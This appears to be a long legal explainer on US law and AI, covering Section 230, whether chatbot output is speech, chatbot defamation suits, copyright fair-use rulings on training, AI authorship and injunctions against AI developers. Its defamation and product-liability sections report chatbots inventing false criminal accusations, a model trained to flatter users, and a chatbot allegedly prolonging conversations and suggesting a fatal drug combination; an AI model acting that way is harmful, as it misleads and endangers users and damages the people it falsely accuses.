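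Section 230 still protects companies that use AI to manage other people's content. In the California case *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court found that a website did not lose its protection by moderating posts with generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts*. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez relied on Section 230 to strike down a California law requiring social networks to remove election deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Protection is less certain for a company that both makes and hosts an image. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material, and *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) suggests that their suit could test the statute.

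Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many suits over chatbots have not depended on Section 230. A company that raises Section 230 and loses may also have to wait to appeal. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's attempt to appeal immediately from rulings against it in the social media litigation, holding that the court did not yet have jurisdiction (Nguyen 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

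Congress could settle the matter by statute. In 2023 Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Cruz objected when Hawley tried to pass it, according to Fortune (2025). If courts keep reasoning as they did in *Bouck*, such a law would mostly confirm their rulings.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

One First Amendment argument is that a model's output is the company's own speech. Developers choose the training data, write rules for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. A game studio also writes rules that determine what its characters say, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech. But nobody at the company chooses, or even reads, the sentence a user receives. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, made this objection in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. It argued that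 text a model generates by statistical methods lacks the human intent that makes something speech.

The other argument relies on the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a person may have a right to read a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has no free speech rights.

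In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reported, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to protected media such as video games. According to Courthouse News, Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembles those media, not merely whether it does.

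She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want. Barrett wondered whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Neither passage settles whether the First Amendment protects the output of a chatbot, which writes text instead of arranging it. The majority's reasoning would help a developer more if it can point to detailed rules for its model's answers than if the model mainly learned to please its users.

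Conway's reluctance drew strong criticism. Eric Goldman wrote on his blog that it was clearly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He also thought the company had weakened its case by not claiming the words as its own, but he saw why it might have avoided doing so, since a company that says it is the publisher is easier to sue for defamation. FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. The digital rights group EFF worried that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

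EFF's example is persuasive, and courts will probably find that at least some output is protected. But that would not end most injury suits, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or defamation, and its protection against ordinary negligence claims is uncertain. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two readers who had relied on its mushroom guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the publisher had not written the book and had no duty to check it. An AI company could cite that case when its chatbot gives bad advice, but the company looks more like the book's author than its publisher.

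### Can a court separate the design from the words?

Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by suing over a product's design. Their most important success came in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health with allegedly addictive features and awarded her millions of dollars. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

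The judge refused on June 9. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", according to Mondaq. She had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. On the First Amendment, she reasoned that *Moody* concerned a platform's choices about content and did not address harm from design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content has some appellate support. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts let that state's attorney general pursue similar claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

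For AI companies, the First Amendment part of this matters more than the Section 230 part, because a chatbot's answers are mostly not third-party content. But the First Amendment part is harder to apply to chatbots, because their design is harder to separate from their content. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever a feed shows, while a chatbot delivers almost everything through text that its maker's model composed.

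Some alleged defects are still easy to separate from the words in a conversation. A judge doesn't need to read any messages to consider whether a companion app should check ages, interrupt a six-hour session or alert a parent. Goldman objected in 2025 that requiring age checks would itself violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court weakened that objection a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

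Other claims are entirely about words, such as an allegation that ChatGPT recommended a fatal combination of drugs. Training a model to flatter users falls somewhere between design and content. It is a design choice that affects conversations on every subject, but users encounter it only in what the model writes. A plaintiff could try to prove it with the company's training records and tests across thousands of conversations, rather than rely on a few disturbing messages. The jury would still need to read the victim's chats to decide what caused the injury. If jurors were told to disregard the content, as the California judge could do with Instagram, they would have little on which to base a decision.

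### Defamation by chatbot

A defamation plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant conveyed a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) held that the First Amendment also requires public officials to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases extended this requirement to public figures.

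Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that Walters faced an accusation of embezzlement. On May 19, 2025, a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment for three reasons, which Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen warnings about errors, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
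2. Walters did not prove fault. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. The judge refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would amount to strict liability.
3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he had not asked for the retraction he needed to seek punitive damages.

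The case against OpenAI was unusually weak, so its victory is little guide to how a court would rule if an employer believed a false accusation and withdrew a job offer. The court's reliance on warnings could matter more. If a general notice that AI makes mistakes were always enough to defeat a claim, almost nobody could sue successfully, even though companies also promote their chatbots as places to find answers.

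Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the Capitol, and they settled that August. He then sued Google in Delaware, citing 22 statements, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

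The ruling is a limited defeat for Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that a Delaware complaint need only describe a conceivable claim, a lower standard than in federal court. Adams did not decide whether Section 230 applies, because Google did not raise it in the motion, or whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the sake of argument that it can.

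Starbuck's evidence includes output in which Google's AI allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before discovery. It is unlikely to survive discovery unless Google's records support it, because a chatbot can invent user counts and motives as easily as it can invent criminal records.

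The letters Starbuck sent Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, look more useful, because all 22 statements came after them. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, Starbuck, unlike Walters, would have evidence of knowledge. He would still have to show that particular people at Google acted with actual malice, which is difficult when nobody there wrote the statements.

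A private business may find it easier to win than a public figure would. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI search summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. Google said it had fixed the problem quickly, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* found that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim. Unless a court treats Wolf River as a public figure, showing negligence may be enough for it to recover its proven losses.

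### Can the government make developers publish safety information?

The First Amendment also protects people from being forced to speak, so developers can use it to challenge laws that require them to publish training data or safety plans. Courts usually apply a demanding test to compelled speech, but they are more lenient when the law requires disclosure of commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

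*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that rule. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. It said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

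A summary of training data fits *Zauderer* fairly well because it consists of facts about the company's own product. Judge Bernal took a similar view when he refused to block California's training-data law. The Ninth Circuit could give developers a firmer answer when it decides xAI's appeal. A report that someone has stolen a model, or that a model has injured someone, is also largely factual.

Safety frameworks are more vulnerable because they contain judgments as well as facts. The Ninth Circuit ruled against California twice in 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not require online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went only to the attorney general on request. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made social networks report how they defined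 and dealt with hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish its assessment of whether a model might cause mass deaths also compels an opinion on a disputed question.

The states' better answer is that a frontier developer describes how it tests and secures its own product, rather than judging what others may say. California's SB 53 also has the developer write its own framework and does not dictate a conclusion about the risk. It therefore resembles a law requiring a chemical plant to publish its emergency plan more than it resembles the laws in the two 2024 cases. But the argument would be weaker if a state made developers assess whether their chatbots spread misinformation.

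A rule requiring labels on the output itself can fail simply because the label is too large. In October 2024 Judge Mendez blocked most of another California law, which restricted election deepfakes and required a label on satirical ones. The required label would have filled the whole screen of the video at issue.

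## Is training AI on copyrighted work lawful?

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work. Developers copy huge numbers of works to train a model, often without permission, so whether training is lawful depends mostly on a defence called fair use. In 2025 two federal trial judges accepted that defence for generative models, which produce new text, images or sound, though one of them expected developers to lose most future cases. The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the defence in September 2026, but the product in that case was a search tool that did not generate new text.

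### The four factors

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic copied books to train Claude. The company made a working copy of each book it selected, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into numbers called tokens, which it copied repeatedly during training. The authors suing Anthropic argued that the finished model also held compressed copies of their books, and the judge assumed this was true.

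Each of these copies infringes copyright unless a defence applies. To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Commercial copying is harder to justify. Judges care more about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. People read a novel for pleasure and use a model to draft emails or write code, so this factor usually helps developers.
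2. **The nature of the work.** Novels get more protection than collections of facts. This factor seldom decides a case.
3. **The amount copied.** Developers copy whole works, but judges ask whether that was reasonable for the purpose and how much of the work reaches the public.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** Most of the disagreement over AI concerns which kinds of lost income count.

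The developer has to prove the defence, and winning on one factor does not guarantee winning overall.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Three authors sued, and Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on June 23, 2025.

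Alsup found training "spectacularly" transformative. He compared the model to a reader who absorbs good writing and then writes something new, and he thought it unthinkable to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. But the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users text that infringed their copyrights, and Anthropic had added software to prevent this. Alsup wrote that the authors would have a different case if users had received infringing text.

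He also approved the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced the print copy with a digital one. But Anthropic had put the pirated copies in a permanent library and kept them even after deciding not to train on them, which Alsup treated as a separate use that training could not excuse. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file straight after training. In an August order refusing to pause the case, Alsup (2025) repeated a concession by Anthropic's lawyer that a research purpose does not entitle someone to take any textbook they want.

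### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case brought against Meta by 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. It found that publishers often did not own the rights to license books for AI training, and only one quoted a price. Meta then trained its Llama models on books from LibGen, a pirate library.

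Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but considered market harm more important. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) examines three kinds of harm. The first is that a model might reproduce the books, but even prompts designed to extract them produced no more than about 50 words at a time. The second is the loss of licence fees for training. Chhabria refused to count these because an author is owed a fee only if the use is not fair, which makes the argument circular.

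The third is market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce large numbers of new ones, which take sales from the originals without copying any of them. Chhabria thought this would hurt little-known writers most. AI books might not reduce Agatha Christie's sales much, he wrote, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He expected copyright owners to win many cases with this argument.

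The argument that AI-written books would compete with the originals did not succeed in this case, because the authors had barely raised it. They offered no evidence that Llama could write books that competed with theirs, or that such books had reduced their sales. They also needed to show that training on copyrighted books made Llama a greater threat than it would otherwise have been. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on sales after one Llama release. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta on the training claim, but stressed that his decision bound only these 13 authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. A claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them remained open.

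Dilution is a plausible account of how AI could hurt writers, but it extends copyright beyond its usual scope. The law does not protect a genre or a style, so a novelist normally cannot object when a rival publishes another spy story. Chhabria answered that competition from AI is unfair when it benefits from expression the developer copied. Proving that benefit may require comparing models trained with and without copyrighted books, and developers have most of the evidence.

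### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its material, ROSS hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos. The contractor based the memos' questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. ROSS's tool answered users' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy, and never displayed the headnotes.

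On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS's use of Westlaw headnotes to train its legal research tool was not fair use. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's tool did the same job as Westlaw. ROSS could have trained on the opinions alone but found the headnotes easier, and "ease is not a justification for copying". Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the court found harm in both the legal research market and a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

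The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. In a footnote, they distinguished the system in this case from generative models, which can produce original expression. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but the main suits against frontier developers are in New York and California.

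### Where the judges disagree

| Question | Alsup (*Bartz*) | Chhabria (*Kadrey*) | Third Circuit (*ROSS*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the training transformative? | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Does competition from new works that copy nothing count as harm? | No | Yes, and it may decide the case | Not at issue; ROSS was building a direct rival |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | No | No | Yes |
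| Can the purpose of training excuse a pirated download? | No, at least if the company keeps the copy for other uses | Potentially; the download and the training belong together | Not at issue |
| Does it matter that the developer could have used other material? | Little, because training needs so much text | Little | Yes |

The sharpest disagreement is between the two California judges. Alsup wrote that using books to train a model harms authors no more than teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing works. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a model can produce countless books with very little effort. Chhabria is right about the difference in scale, but Alsup's view is closer to the usual rule that copyright does not protect authors from competitors who do not copy them.

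The courts may disagree less about licence fees than they appear to. The Third Circuit counted the fees in a case where the use was hardly transformative, while Chhabria excluded them because training Llama was highly transformative. Another court could therefore accept both positions.

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. In July 2025 he let the authors represent other copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirate collections, and that September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covered about 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million, because the collections contained many duplicates and the class included only books that met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration. The payment comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, and authors often share it with their publishers.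 The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

Copyright owners can ask for statutory damages instead of proving how much money they lost. These damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
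| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic would have done better at trial than by settling only if the jury had awarded less than about $3,100 per work. Even a 2% chance of the maximum award would have meant an expected cost of nearly $1.5 billion. The evidence of wilfulness was also strong. A co-founder knew the books were pirated when he downloaded them, and chief executive Dario Amodei had written of avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books. An appeal might have reduced a huge award, but a company that loses at trial usually has to post security to delay payment while it appeals.

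Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement released only past claims, so it gave Anthropic no licence for future training and no protection from suits over what Claude writes. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now manages its case together with suits by authors and other newspapers. Nearly 400 more news publishers sued the two companies in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*. The parties have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, but he had not ruled by November.

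The Times has two advantages that the authors suing Anthropic and Meta lacked. It alleges that ChatGPT sometimes repeated its articles word for word, and it can argue that people who get the news from a chatbot have less reason to subscribe. Chhabria thought that a model able to report current events accurately might greatly harm print news. But his opinion does not bind Stein, who must follow the federal appeals court in New York. That court counted lost licence fees as market harm in a 1990s case about photocopied journal articles, but it has refused to count them where the use was transformative.

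On September 1, 2026, the Trump administration intervened in support of OpenAI in The New York Times' copyright case. In its brief, the Justice Department called AI training "extraordinarily" transformative and invoked national security (The Straits Times, *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The department also warned that paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work the companies had taken (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

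The brief is only advice to the judge. Its best legal argument is that courts should assess training separately from anything a model later reproduces, because fair use depends on the particular use. Copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thought the department was mostly right. The brief's national security argument is weaker. Judges may consider public benefits under the fourth fair use factor, but Chhabria mainly considered benefits for creative expression and thought Llama's ability to help people with their taxes hardly mattered.

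The government has not been consistent. In May 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that whether training is lawful depends on the facts of each case, including the source of the works and the market for licences (Mondaq, *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*). Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Justice Department's brief surprised key agencies. In November, Democratic lawmakers complained to Attorney General Todd Blanche that the department had not followed proper procedure (Weld, 2026, *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter*).

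OpenAI is also trying to narrow the case by arguing that the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* bars four news companies from holding it responsible for infringement by others (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the claims about its own copying will remain.

### The fight over users' chats

In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations users had deleted. The publishers feared that OpenAI would lose evidence of people using the chatbot to read their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

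The two sides then fought over which logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the news organisations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept, but accepted its offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this proposal, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

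Wang reasoned that conversations could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the plaintiffs' work even if they contained none of its text. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked this kind of evidence. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected them well enough. Removing names may not hide someone who describes an unusual illness or job, so users depend heavily on the lawyers obeying that order. In July the Times and other media organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of withholding evidence. OpenAI denied the accusation.

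### Music and images

Music companies have often settled with AI companies by agreeing to license their music. Universal Music settled with the AI song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno the next month. Music publishers have also sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025 a California judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while that case continued, because the publishers had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm.

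In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists allege that an image model contains compressed copies of their pictures. The trial is due in April 2027. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. In his reasoning about Claude, Alsup assumed that users never received infringing copies, so a developer whose model produces a recognisable Shrek on request cannot rely on that reasoning.

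### What each outcome would cost a developer

If appeals courts follow Judge Alsup, developers could train on any book they obtained lawfully. A million used books at $10 each would cost $10 million, plus scanning, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Developers would need to record where their data came from and delete pirated files. They would still have to stop their models from reproducing protected text.

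Accepting the dilution theory would cost developers far more. HarperCollins reportedly agreed in 2024 to license books to a technology company for $5,000 each. Alsup found that Anthropic would need hundreds of thousands of books per model, even if it also used plenty of other text. At the HarperCollins price, 300,000 books would cost $1.5 billion. Developers might avoid the genres most exposed to AI competition or use older books whose copyright has expired. They could also pay writers to produce examples, as Alsup noted Anthropic could have done. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that such rulings would stop AI development, because the companies expect to earn enough to pay.

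If courts count lost licence fees as harm, each deal a developer signs will help later plaintiffs show that a market for licences exists. Developers would also find it harder to avoid such deals, even for works that face no competition from AI.

The Justice Department argues that compulsory payment would leave the market to companies that can afford to pay. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could pay a $1.5 billion bill, but a start-up could not. That concern is reasonable, but a collective licence with fees based on revenue would reduce it. Litigation also favours rich companies. ROSS no longer operates, and few start-ups could have paid what Anthropic paid.

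The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. If a model contains copies of books, a court could in theory order the developer to destroy the model. Judge Chhabria expected that in most cases a losing developer would instead pay for a licence. Destroying a model would harm its users as well as its developer, so judges would probably hesitate to order it if money could compensate the copyright owners.

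### Can an AI be an author?

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human.

The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright belongs first to the author, but a machine cannot own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children. Congress also mentioned machines several times in the Act, always as tools rather than authors. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

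The ruling does not prevent people from owning work they make with AI. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court declined to consider this because he raised it too late. Courts have yet to settle how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office says that a prompt alone is generally not enough, but that people can protect their own creative arrangement or alteration of AI output.

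The ruling could also affect developers' own software, since code that a model wrote without enough creative input from a person may have no copyright. If such code leaked, the developer would have to rely on contracts and trade secret law to stop competitors from using it.

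## Can a court order a company to stop or change AI development?

A judge can forbid a company to train or release a model if doing so would break the law. As of early December 2026, no American judge appears to have done this on the grounds that a model was too dangerous. Narrower orders are common. In November 2025, for example, a federal judge in California temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" in its Sora video app, because the company that owns the name would probably win its trademark claim. Florida now wants a court to restrict the development of OpenAI's models, and a group of subscribers is suing the leading developers for agreeing to slow down.

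### The test for an injunction

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must pass a four-part test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) applied it when Elon Musk sought an injunction against OpenAI. The plaintiff must show that:

1. they will probably win the case
2. they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money cannot make good
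3. the hardship they would suffer without the order outweighs the hardship it would cause the defendant
4. the order is in the public interest

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests in any case. Federal courts in California accept a weaker case on the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the plaintiff, but they still require irreparable harm to be likely.

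The requirement in *Winter* that irreparable harm be likely makes it hard to stop an improbable catastrophe. Suppose a judge believes that a new model has a 2% chance of killing a million people, and that a six-month delay to remove the danger would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected loss is 20,000 lives, or $200 billion at $10 million a life, so releasing the model without the delay would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. But a 2% chance does not make the deaths likely, so on a strict reading of *Winter* the judge should refuse the injunction. The plaintiff could reply that exposing people to such a risk is itself a harm, and some judges might agree.

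The plaintiff must also identify a law that the developer is breaking. No federal statute forbids training a dangerous model, and a negligence claim normally requires that someone has already been injured. Congress could make such cases easier, as it did for water pollution. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. A federal appeals court could not find that the fibres would probably make anyone ill, but it still required the company to stop dumping within a reasonable time because federal water pollution law covered discharges that endangered health. Anthropic's draft bill would give courts a similar basis for acting early by allowing the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model.

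### Suing over a disaster that has not happened

Standing is another obstacle when the feared injury is in the future. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The interception they feared depended on five uncertain steps. They had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger. It acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and later decisions treat that as an alternative test.

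Suppose a nurse in Denver sues to stop the release of an AI model because it could help terrorists make a deadly virus. For her to be harmed, the model must be capable of this, its safeguards must fail, someone must make and release the virus, and she must catch it. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, her risk is below 1%.

Even a small risk can sometimes be enough for standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule that might give roughly one person in 200,000 a non-fatal skin cancer, because a few of the group's nearly half a million members would probably get it. But scientists could calculate that risk from evidence about radiation and disease, whereas estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are mostly personal judgments, and experts disagree about them enormously. The fact that everyone else was in danger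 too would not count against the nurse, because courts can hear complaints about widely shared injuries if the injuries are concrete.

In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They lost, and an appeals court later held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue. Plaintiffs who fear AI have better evidence in one respect, because several AI executives have warned that their technology could end in disaster, whereas the physicists insisted that the collider was safe. However, a warning about AI in general does not show that a particular model will soon hurt a particular person.

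The same Hawaii court dealt with the closest private suit over AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who represented himself, wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had once endorsed. Hunt's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, lists his claims as product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. One condition was that OpenAI return to its promise to devote 20% of its resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president.

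The judge dismissed the case on September 17, 2025, without deciding whether OpenAI was right about that. Her ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025), relied on earlier decisions that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the case and that broad concerns or expertise are not enough. Hunt then amended his complaint and asked for another emergency order. According to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), the judge told OpenAI to respond. No injunction appears to have followed.

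### Why a state can sue when a private person can't

State attorneys general have several advantages over Hunt. Legislatures authorise them to enforce consumer protection laws on the public's behalf, and they usually do not have to show that the state itself has suffered a loss. They can also sue in their own state's courts, where the federal rules on standing do not apply.

Even in federal court, a state can sue to protect its residents' health and welfare, under a doctrine called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In 1907 the Supreme Court let Georgia sue over sulphur fumes drifting in from copper smelters in Tennessee. In 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, it let Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to rising seas, challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Court described the risk of catastrophic harm as remote but real. It found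 it sufficient that regulation would reduce the risk somewhat, even though other countries would go on polluting. A state could give the same answer if OpenAI argued that halting its work was pointless because its competitors would continue.

These rules only get a state into court. It must still prove that the company broke the law.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) brings claims under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and for negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state wants damages, permanent court orders against these practices, and a penalty of up to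 $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that the state had cited a federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that its claims rested only on state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge agreed that the court had no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

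On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. In the motion, he also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

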